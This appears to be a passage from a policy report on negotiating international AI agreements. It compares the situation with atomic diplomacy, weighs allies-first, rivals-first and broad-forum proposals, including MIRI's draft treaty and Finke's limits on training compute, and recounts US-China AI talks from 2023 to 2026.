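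Vermeer would consider something like an IAEA for AI if the technology stays costly, turns out to be very dangerous, and relies on hardware that governments can monitor. If dangerous systems become cheap to build on ordinary computers, he would look instead to the shared norms and trusted scientific bodies of genetic engineering. Nobody yet knows which conditions will hold, but they clearly affect who needs to agree first. Only a few states would need to agree at the start in the first case, while in the second a bargain between two rivals would leave out most of the people able to do harm.

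Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues, also at RAND, contrasted the Baruch Plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance* (2025). In Hatz's summary, they conclude that Moscow rejected the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that rivals will not see any proposal as fair if it locks in one country's advantage. The treaty became possible only when each superpower was vulnerable to the other and both gained from keeping other countries from getting the bomb. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance in AI would be.

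The warning about locking in an advantage fits the dispute over Baruch's stages. The contrast with the NPT is less clear-cut, because that treaty mostly restrained other states, and the superpowers might have found this easier to agree on even without mutual vulnerability. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) find that only one multilateral approach, combining non-proliferation with norms on use, has a strong precedent for powerful technologies with military uses. Much the same caution applies to this finding, because the precedent is strongest for leading states restraining everyone else.

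*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from five international security agreements rather than a single episode. This adds variety, but governments concluded all five agreements, so the sample leaves out failed attempts such as Baruch's.

### Where the two technologies differ

In 2021, Zaidi and Dafoe published a list of differences between AI and atomic energy, and later researchers have added to it. They did not ask how each difference should affect the choice of negotiating partners, so the effects below are this report's inferences.

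| Difference from 1945 | Case for allies first | Case for rivals first | Case for broad membership first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monopoly | Weaker | Stronger | Little change |
| Chips as the only scarce input | Stronger | Weaker | Weaker |
| Harder verification | Stronger for testing methods | Stronger for agreeing on them | Weaker |
| No obvious plateau in strategic value | Weaker | Stronger, though a deal is harder | Weaker |
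| Private developers | Slightly stronger | Weaker if the talks are secret | Little change |
| Widely spread knowledge | Slightly weaker | Weaker for cheap systems | Stronger for cheap systems |
| Large economic value | Little change | Weaker | Stronger |

In 1945 only the United States had the bomb, and the Soviet Union could offer little more than a promise to stop trying to build one. No country has a comparable monopoly on AI. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that in DeepSeek's own tests roughly matched one OpenAI had previewed four months earlier. A rival that close behind has something to give up, and the two sides could stop at the same moment, as the three largest navies did in 1922. This is the best argument for approaching the rival early. But close competition is also dangerous, and Hatz describes a model of technology races by Stafford, Trager and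 Dafoe in which closely matched competitors create particular risks.

Zaidi and Dafoe also thought in 2021 that relations among the great powers were less zero-sum than in the 1940s. That view has become harder to defend now that the American government, as Vermeer notes, has used export controls on advanced AI hardware to preserve its advantage.

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) proposes a non-proliferation agreement for these chips that would build on existing export controls. There is a strong reason for Washington to negotiate with its allies first, since it could not restrict the chip supply for long without their help. The Taiwanese firm TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from the Dutch firm ASML, while the American firm Nvidia dominates their design.

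AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) disputes the comparison between chips and uranium. It cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China, predicts that Chinese firms will eventually make their own, and notes that better algorithms can reduce the need for chips. These are serious objections to permanent control, but uranium was not as scarce as the commentary implies. Ord writes that the United States and Britain controlled about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore by the end of the war, but that low-grade ore was too plentiful for them to keep control in the long run. In both cases, controlling the input delays a rival by some years. The difficulty with starting there is that it may also persuade the rival that the allies intend to exclude it.

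Verification looks harder for AI because software produces nothing like a test explosion, which instruments can detect from far away, and because finished models can be copied. Hatz cites a more hopeful study by Baker, who thinks governments could reduce the problem to a level they have managed with nuclear weapons if they focused on chips and prepared the methods in advance. Allies could test such methods on each other at little risk. But they could not learn on their own what Beijing would let inspectors see, so engineers from both rivals would need to work on the design fairly early. A large forum could vote for inspection, as the UNAEC majority did, without anyone learning more about whether the rival would accept it.

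Additional nuclear weapons add much less value once a state can retaliate after any attack. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which the value of better AI levels off in the same way. The AI Frontiers commentary stresses that a single crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the usefulness of AI grows gradually. If both are right, an AI treaty would have no clear starting threshold to prohibit, such as a first test, and no level of capability at which rivals would feel safe enough to stop. Allies who stopped by themselves would keep falling behind, so they would need their rival's agreement more than the atomic powers did, and would find it harder to get.

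Boudreaux and colleagues' condition of mutual vulnerability might therefore never arise by itself. Hatz describes a proposal by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to create a substitute, in which each power could attack the other's critical AI infrastructure and so deter it from seeking dominance. Such deterrence might give rivals a reason to talk, but it would also make them want to hide the sites that inspectors need to see.

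Private ownership of AI mostly makes it harder to approach the rival. Truman could have ordered the government's own plants to stop making bombs, but a president would probably need a law or the company's consent to stop a company from training a model. Either would make a secret offer difficult. Allies matter a little more, because companies could move work to countries outside the agreement.

Anyone can read much of the basic science, but Vermeer thinks that viable systems still need very high levels of technology and expertise. This makes the spread of knowledge less important at the frontier, much of which two governments could cover for a time. They could do little about cheaper systems, which would need rules in many more countries.

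AI's economic value brings other countries into negotiations sooner than in the atomic case. Atomic electricity was only a hope in 1945, whereas businesses around the world already use AI. If two rivals halted their most advanced work, companies elsewhere could take their customers. Governments without leading companies would also want to know whether they could still buy the technology. They therefore have a reason to demand an early hearing, and the leading states have access to offer in return.

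### What the critics reject

The AI Frontiers commentary mainly objects that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon. It says that basing policy on nuclear history leads people to expect too much control over who gets AI, and takes time away from writing rules for particular uses. It prefers standards bodies and existing regulators, and its models include the International Civil Aviation Organization.

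Hatz argues that few researchers need AI and nuclear technology to be alike. They draw on nuclear history for a vocabulary for rivalry and deterrence, examples of what to avoid, and evidence that governments have considered very ambitious plans. Ord makes a similarly modest claim, describing the bomb's development as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land". On this view, the history shows mechanisms that could operate again, but not how talks on AI will end.

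The reply works well for some lessons. Any official who controls secret information can win arguments as Groves did, whatever the technology. The reply works less well for warnings about what a rival will refuse. Hatz argues that such warnings apply only if the cause of the earlier failure is present again, though the two cases need not be closely similar. If Stalin refused Baruch's plan because he was determined to have a bomb, his refusal is little guide to how a Chinese government would answer a fairer or less fair offer on AI. It is a much better guide if he refused because the plan froze an American lead. The atomic record supports both explanations, and it is not enough to decide between them.

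Hatz's evidence that the comparison is useful is also limited, because she included only works that engaged closely with a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. She therefore mostly counted researchers who had already found the comparison worth making.

The critics' own precedent, the civil aviation organisation, also has a weakness. It suits technologies whose users want common standards, as may be the case for most uses of AI, but it offers little guidance on how to stop two rivals from building something that each fears the other will have first.

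## Proposals on whom to approach first about frontier AI

Since 2023, some writers on frontier AI have recommended starting with allies, others with the main rival, and others with a broad membership. Some have suggested starting with regulation at home or with an agreement among countries that have no frontier developers. Most of these writers argue at length for what an agreement should contain and leave readers to infer the order of partners from who would sign first.

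### A coalition of democracies

The best-known allies-first proposal comes from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes an "entente" of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with a growing number of countries that supported it. Amodei hoped that its adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the same bargain than continuing to compete. He compared the sharing of benefits to Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace. But the United States approached Moscow about the atomic agency Eisenhower had proposed before it drafted anything with its allies, so that precedent supports a different order.

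Amodei has since given China a larger place. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* still found mainly an alliance of like-minded democracies, walled off by supply chains and export controls, in an essay he published in June 2026. That September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee, as some banks do with their regulators.
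- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- The United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei added that the steps need not follow in strict order. In November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) restated the third step as American coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". His latest position is a loose version of allies first, since talks with China could begin before the democracies finish negotiating among themselves. He still rejects a halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

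This condition limits how much the democracies could do alone. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks they can slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones. He hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety research. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead at about seven months. If that is right, the democracies could delay by about seven months on their own, and would need Chinese restraint for the remaining five to seventeen months. Export controls might lengthen the lead, but they also give China a reason to refuse that restraint.

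Stimson warned in 1945 that an Anglo-American bloc would drive the Soviet Union into a secret race, and Amodei's critics make a similar objection. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, in the magazine Current Affairs, likens his entente to the armed alliances of 1914 and says he ignores the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive measures look aggressive to another. Bauschard cites a warning that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were about to gain a lasting advantage. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, calling the September essay an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American hegemony.

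These reactions show that a bloc can cause resentment, but not that it makes a rival work faster. Stalin's emergency bomb programme was already under way when Stimson wrote his warning, and Chinese companies were building advanced models under American chip controls well before Amodei made his pacing proposal. A coalition might do little to speed up a race that has already begun. It seems more likely to affect whether China accepts inspection, because Beijing would have to admit inspectors from governments that were openly trying to keep China behind.

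A coalition that slowed its own companies would also differ from the bloc Stimson feared, which kept producing bomb material. Evaluators inside American companies could give Beijing some evidence that the slowdown was real. But Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not agree to any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to use "the threat of throttling" as a bargaining chip to get a mutual deal. Amodei, by contrast, wants to keep the export controls during the talks and has not named a concession on them that China could earn.

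Amodei's language may cause a smaller problem. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a letter to the Straits Times, Falcucci doubts that China will negotiate after Amodei has called it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate against a common threat, but admits that the study did not cover the leaders who would make the decision.

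Under another kind of allies-first plan, the allies would build advanced AI jointly. In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, suggested the satellite consortium INTELSAT as a model. INTELSAT gave allies a share without waiting for a world conference, but it also did not need the Soviet Union. If China stayed out of a joint AI project, the project might become the leading competitor in the race it was meant to calm. Supporters could answer that a fixed date for renegotiation, like INTELSAT's, would give China a chance to join, and that a single project would at least end the race among companies in the member countries.

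### Starting at home

In 2026 employees of the frontier companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that 1,224 of them signed it and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The letter warns that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict.

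The signatories wanted pacing to be international, but their letter also started a debate about how much one country could do first. *AI 2040*, an earlier plan from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, had international coordination come before serious domestic regulation. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* says it may be better to start with domestic rules and then expand them. The group expects slower American progress to slow China too, because Chinese companies benefit from American models. mtslive's *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI alone, since people who call for coordination with China sometimes also argue that Chinese companies are far behind.

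Amodei's November essay is mainly about this domestic stage. It outlines American legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how far companies could let AI systems improve their successors, and would govern the overall pace of frontier development.

A government that starts by inspecting its own companies can point to those inspections when it negotiates with a rival. But domestic law can also restrict its negotiators, as the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restricted Baruch. An American AI law could avoid this by letting the president adjust its limits under an international agreement. Without such a clause, Congress might fix the pace of AI development before any foreign government had a say.

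### The United States and China first

Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison made an early case for the United States to approach its rival China first in *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023. They argued that the two countries were the only AI superpowers and had little time to prevent the most dangerous uses. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet and tell each other privately how they saw the risks and what they were doing about them. Experts from both countries would continue the discussion, and other states would join later, perhaps through a body like the IAEA. Kissinger and Allison took American-Soviet arms control as their precedent, but warned that AI differs from nuclear weapons because private companies build it and anyone can copy software.

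Bill Bishop's *US-China Strategic AI Dialogue (SAID) Proposal* gives more detail about how talks would work. Bishop, who writes the newsletter Sinocism and drafted the plan with an AI model, wants senior officials to meet every quarter in a neutral country, with working groups between meetings. They would discuss dangers that neither country can prevent alone, such as an accidental nuclear escalation, and later offer any successful rules to other countries. He expects both sides to keep competing. China Books Review's *Before parity* argues that the United States should act early because it has little time to shape the rules before China catches up. China could use the same reasoning to delay talks until it has caught up.

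The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that thinks superintelligence would probably cause human extinction, has published the most detailed rivals-first plan. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a full draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. A bilateral deal would therefore leave only a short time to bring in everybody else.

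The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. The council could later admit other states with power over AI development, though Scher and colleagues want to keep it small so that the parties can change the rules quickly. Any country could join the agreement itself, and members would receive security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Countries that stayed out would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and possibly sanctions and visa bans. If a country kept trying to build superintelligence, the coalition would disrupt the work. The NPT has no comparable provision for countries that never joined.

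The draft measures training in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run uses. It sets the following limits, which the parties could change:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with less than 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring by the coalition |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
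| Research that advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Banned, with checks through interviews and whistleblowers |

The ban would cover new models on the scale of DeepSeek's R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, but people could keep using existing ones. The chip limit makes the ban on large training runs hard to evade. An H100 in steady use can perform very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 16 of them would take about two years to reach the banned level. But they would pass the lower threshold in about a week, so a small laboratory outside the monitored facilities could skip the approval process fairly easily.

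Scher and colleagues would phase in these rules. Intelligence agencies and police would help find existing chips, and governments would track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first need physical access to the chips. Later, tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips might replace some inspection visits and allow more uses. The research ban might also expand over time.

Jeremie Harris, whose firm Gladstone AI wrote an assessment of AI risk for the American government, doubts that any such treaty is possible. In an interview published as Shapira's *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, he says a treaty would have to pass the Senate. He expects Trump and Xi to agree on a halt only after an AI disaster that kills many people, and he thinks nobody yet has the technology to check confidently that China had stopped.

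The MIRI group would answer that governments can start with human inspectors, because frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. This is a fair reply for large data centres but less convincing for research, since a few people can develop a better algorithm and leave little for an inspector to find. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks a pact could work without trust if it had shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Under either argument, countries would still need to verify each other's restraint, because it may be dangerous for one side to hold back alone.

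MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares such an intrusive agreement to a wartime alliance to explain why rivals might accept it. Its examples of rivals who joined forces against a greater danger include Athens and Sparta against Persia, and the Western Allies and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. MIRI prefers this comparison to non-proliferation because the agreement would stop the superpowers too, and would last only until people had learned to build superintelligence safely. MIRI assumes that one of the two governments is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, and that the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

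The essay concedes that the threat from AI may not be clear, external or possible to defeat. The comparison is also difficult because the Allies could not expect to gain from a German victory, while a government that broke an AI agreement might expect to win the race. Nor did the Allies have to show each other their most secret work. Roosevelt and Churchill hid the atomic bomb from Stalin while all three were fighting Hitler, so in the alliance that MIRI relies on most, allies concealed the technology they would later need to control.

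### A broad forum

Proposals that start with a broad membership usually call for a framework convention or an agency like the IAEA. The leaders of OpenAI suggested in May 2023 that superintelligence would eventually need something like the IAEA. The IAEA is a weak precedent for starting with a broad membership, since a few governments wrote its statute before the wider membership met to adopt it.

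A framework convention sets general aims and leaves binding limits to later protocols. Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed one for AI in 2024. The usual model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which imposed no binding cuts in emissions; the Montreal Protocol added limits two years later. Finke objects that AI develops much faster than the ozone layer was thinning, so parties could not safely wait for a second agreement before restricting anything. He would keep the two stages but have a limit on training in force from the start.

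The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaigning group, proposes that governments make the treaty through a constituent assembly. A first group of states would agree on the assembly's mandate and rules, then invite all other states. The assembly would write the founding charter and adopt it by vote, so no single government could block the text. Baruch's own plan differed in that the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

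The group's precedent is the American constitution. Delegates from five states met at Annapolis in 1786 and called for a convention of all thirteen, which met in Philadelphia the next year. The constitution took effect among the states that had ratified it once nine had done so, which meant a small state could not block the others. Rhode Island sent no delegates to Philadelphia and did not join until 1790, but it was too small to wreck the union. By contrast, the Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) estimates that the United States and China have about 75 and 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power. An assembly could outvote them and still leave about 90 per cent of that power outside its rules, much as the majority for Baruch's plan could not bind the Soviet Union.

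Supporters can reply that the assembly would give other countries a fairer say and produce a text that the two powers might join under public pressure. The group has also appealed to Donald Trump and Xi to lead the process, which suggests it does not expect the assembly to succeed without them.

### Middle powers

Middle powers such as Canada, Japan and the Netherlands could organise before the United States and China reach a deal. The Korea Times suggests that middle powers, which want a say over AI but lack the computing power to build rival frontier models, pool their resources as a complement to American-Chinese talks. Alex Amadori and colleagues went further in a 2025 paper, proposing a coalition of middle powers that would use trade restrictions to deter any country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. The coalition would gain strength as more countries joined.

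Middle powers have influenced earlier agreements, as European governments did with INTELSAT and Mexico and Sweden did with the NPT. In both cases, though, they improved an agreement that the leading powers already wanted.

The middle powers' best source of pressure on AI is the supply of chips. But Taiwan and the Netherlands, which are essential to that supply, rely on American military protection and would be reluctant to cut off American companies. More modestly, middle powers could agree on inspection methods and on the benefits they want in return for joining, and then bring both to Washington and Beijing. They would have more influence if they did this before the two powers settled a text.

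### Which obligations come first

These plans also differ in who takes on obligations first. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager call their combination of non-proliferation and norms of use "NPT+". Countries without the most dangerous technology would agree not to acquire it, while those that had it would accept limits on its use. Countries that are behind would therefore make most of the early sacrifices, as they did under the NPT. The two leaders would find this easier to accept than a halt, but it would not stop either of them from building more capable systems. It would also be hard to apply to China, which is behind the United States but is one of the leaders whose agreement the plan needs.

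Scher and colleagues' draft would instead restrict everyone's training, so its parties would also have to decide when to lift the restrictions. Finke looked at eight treaties or pairs of treaties, including the Washington naval treaty and the NPT, and found that none set criteria that would end the whole treaty once the parties met them. Most only explained how a party could leave. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed a limit on computing power for training, and considers what would allow them to raise it:

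| Condition for raising the limit | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed date | Easy to verify, with many precedents | The danger may remain, and companies can prepare for the day the limit ends |
| Approval by a council of experts | Can follow progress in safety research | Governments may disagree with the council about the risks |
| No serious AI incidents | Fairly easy to observe | Safety under the limit says little about safety without it, and someone could stage an incident |
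| A single global AI project | Reduces competition | Any country whose membership is required could keep the limits in force by refusing to join |

He recommends a combination, in which the agreement would last five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the limits for two years or let them end. A country could leave earlier, on four months' notice, if extraordinary events led it to do so.

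Finke's notice period is meant for a case in which a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to match the leaders and starts building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so a signatory that gave notice when construction began could be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. If no outsider could realistically build frontier AI, he would leave out the withdrawal clause altogether. The order in which countries join therefore affects their obligations. An agreement that starts with two countries needs an easier exit than one that already includes every possible developer, but an easier exit also gives each of the two less reason to rely on the other.

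### If an agreement collapsed midway

If the atomic plans of 1946 had broken down partway, the two sides would have suffered very different losses, and the same could happen with an AI agreement. The table below combines measures from Scher and colleagues' draft with Finke's notice period. The order of stages it shows is one possibility, and the losses it lists are inferences.

| Stage | American loss if the agreement then collapses | Chinese loss if the agreement then collapses |
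|---|---|---|
| Both declare their chips and data centres | Little, since much is already public | Secrecy about how many chips it has and where it got them |
| Inspectors enter the data centres | Some secrets about how its companies train models | Some training secrets, and evidence of how well its own chips work |
| Both stop the largest training runs | Months of progress, and part of its lead if China has learned from inspections or from American models | Months of progress, while it still has less computing power |
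| Both restrict research | Research teams that have moved to other work, and secrecy about what they were studying | The same |
| One side gives notice | Up to four months if China prepares in secret | Up to four months if the United States prepares in secret |

The first two stages would be harder on China. The United States could use the declarations to find smuggled chips and tighten its export controls, then leave the agreement without having stopped anything. China's stock of chips would be like the two Soviet cards that Henry Wallace accused Baruch of wanting to see first. To avoid this, the parties could stop the largest training runs on the day they exchange declarations. These runs need large data centres that use a lot of electricity, so spies and satellites might detect a serious violation before any inspectors arrived.

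The later stages are more balanced than those of 1946, because neither side would have to destroy anything. Each country would keep its chips on its own territory and could start training again. By the Korea Times' figures, the United States has five times as much computing power as China, so a training run that would occupy all of China's chips for fifty days would occupy all of America's for about ten. The United States could restart from a stronger position, although it would have given up time when it might have extended its lead. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead and could leak sensitive information.

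Four months' notice would give little protection against a member that already had its chips installed. It would not need to build a data centre, and could spend the four months preparing its data and software for the day the limits ended. Finke mentions a possible remedy, in which each party holds a key to the others' AI infrastructure and can shut it down by withholding the key. If this worked, a country could not resume training simply by expelling the inspectors. But each country would have to let its rival switch off computers that its own economy might depend on, and Finke does not assume that governments would have such a system when they signed.

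## Talks between governments on AI, 2023 to 2026

Within about two weeks in the autumn of 2023, governments discussed AI among allies, in a broad forum, and between the two main rivals. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October. On 1 and 2 November, 28 countries, including China, met at Bletchley Park in England. On 15 November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco and agreed that their officials should discuss AI. By then the United States had been restricting China's access to AI chips for a year.

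### Allies: chips, codes and testing

On 7 October 2022 the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and American equipment for making them. It chose this policy alone, before the Netherlands and Japan, which also make essential chipmaking machines, had agreed to matching rules. It then persuaded both countries to agree in January 2023, and their restrictions took effect that summer and autumn.

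These controls bind companies through each country's export law. Officials can check licences and shipments, but they struggle to track a chip after it is sold or to see who is renting it. No treaty binds the governments, so each can relax its own rules. Donald Trump did so in December 2025, when he said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

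The G7 began its work on AI, known as the Hiroshima process, in Hiroshima in May 2023. Its voluntary code asks companies to assess the risks of advanced systems, have them tested and report serious incidents. Since 2025 companies have been able to describe their compliance in a questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

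Britain and the United States also set up government institutes to test AI models. In November 2024 a network of such institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco. Its members were the European Union and nine countries, including Kenya but not China. They tested one of Meta's models together and found that small differences in method could change the results. This would be a serious problem for any treaty that limits dangerous capabilities, because a model might pass in one country and fail in another. The institutes can work on this problem together, but the network gives no member the right to inspect a company or another government's work.

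One negotiation among allies produced a treaty, the Council of Europe's convention on AI. The Council, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened it for signature in September 2024, and Britain, the United States and the European Union signed on the first day. The convention concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and lets governments exempt national security activities. It does not limit how powerful a country's AI systems can be.

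### A broad membership, from Bletchley to Delhi

Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit over the objections of some British politicians. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that a serious strategy had to try to include all the leading AI powers. China signed the summit's declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The most practical work took place on the second day, when a group of friendly governments, without China, agreed with companies to test new models before release.

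More countries took part in the later summits, but they were asked to do less on safety. In Seoul in May 2024, China attended the ministers' session but did not sign its statement, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI joined a set of voluntary safety commitments. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain declined. The British government said the text was too vague about global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice-President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech at the summit, so the two governments seem to have declined for nearly opposite reasons.

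A year later, at the Delhi summit, more than eighty countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. It dealt largely with access to AI and its economic benefits. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The American endorsement is therefore weak evidence of what the United States would accept in a treaty.

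At the United Nations, the United States and China at first supported each other's proposals. The General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe AI in March 2024 and, in July, a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, both by consensus. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel of forty experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with its first full meeting planned for Geneva in July 2026. The panel summarises research on civilian AI and cannot prescribe policy.

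In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The majority was even larger than the one for the Baruch Plan, but it had the same weakness. The Assembly could create a panel without American consent, but the panel cannot make American companies show it anything. It can still help governments that have no AI laboratories of their own to judge what the leading states tell them.

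Meanwhile, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly from the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai a year later. These countries may give China more support in a United Nations forum, which would make the United States less willing to use one.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The talks that Biden and Xi had agreed to took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, both specialists in technology policy, led the American delegation. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials from the science ministry, the internet regulator and the industry ministry. Later accounts often contrast American experts with Chinese diplomats,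 which fits the leaders but not the whole Chinese delegation.

The White House said afterwards that the Americans had raised concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese foreign ministry said China had protested against American restrictions on its AI industry and called for the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI. China brought export controls into a safety meeting, though it did not publicly make their removal a condition of further talks. The governments announced no agreement, and the Geneva group did not meet again under Biden.

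In November 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. Britain, France and the United States had jointly made a similar commitment in 2022, and American officials then urged China and Russia to match it. In September 2024, about sixty countries at a conference on military AI in Seoul endorsed a document containing much the same principle. China did not endorse it, but two months later accepted a shorter version in private talks with the United States.

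This sequence gives some support to approaching the rival directly, since China accepted a commitment with one government that it would not sign alongside sixty. But the Seoul document covered much more than nuclear weapons, so Beijing may have objected to another part of it. The earlier allied commitment evidently did not stop China from agreeing, perhaps because the allies were asking China only for what they had already promised to do themselves. The promise was also easy to make, because neither government was known to want a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, and neither can check the other's command system.

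### AI joins the trade talks

Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their summit in Beijing in May 2026. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that meeting with making the two countries' handling of AI more pragmatic. Trade officials took the next steps. On 20 September, Vice-Premier He Lifeng met the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, in New York for economic talks. They also discussed AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

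Xi then visited Washington and held talks at the White House on 24 September. The Chinese readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (李 and 颜, 2026), quotes him as saying that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other. He was probably referring to chip controls. He also called for continued dialogue and joint efforts to prevent the misuse of AI.

The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about serious incidents. They did not define a serious incident, and Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

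VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes specialists on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for sharing reports, and would probably need technical staff to run the system. He thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to cover serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital.

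Suppose an American company's AI agent entered a Chinese hospital's network by accident. A quick warning could keep Beijing from treating the break-in as a deliberate attack. But a warning detailed enough to help the hospital might also reveal how the agent got in and what the American model could do. The transparency-security trade-off therefore arises even without inspectors. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

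### Shenzhen, November 2026

According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he wanted the two sides to use the next summit, in Shenzhen, to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The allied institutes had been doing this kind of work since 2024, so the United States already had work to share.

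Trump and Xi met on 19 November. UDN's *川習三會習近平指中美經貿加強溝通 川普稱雙方對AI監管有共識* lists officials including Bessent, Greer, the secretary of state Marco Rubio and the commerce secretary Howard Lutnick for the United States, and He Lifeng and the foreign minister Wang Yi for China. Almost all those it names are political, economic or diplomatic officials, and it identifies none as an AI specialist.

Both heads of the AI dialogue therefore attended the summit, which fell in the month when the dialogue was due to meet. News reports of the summit do not describe a separate session of the dialogue, and it is unclear whether one took place by the end of November. The national leaders discussed AI themselves, which may have been all that either government wanted at that stage.

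The main result became public on 20 November, when Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described two different rules in the remarks reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The first covers "any military decisions", while the second is that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. A general who ordered an offensive and then let software choose thousands of targets would satisfy the second rule and break the first.

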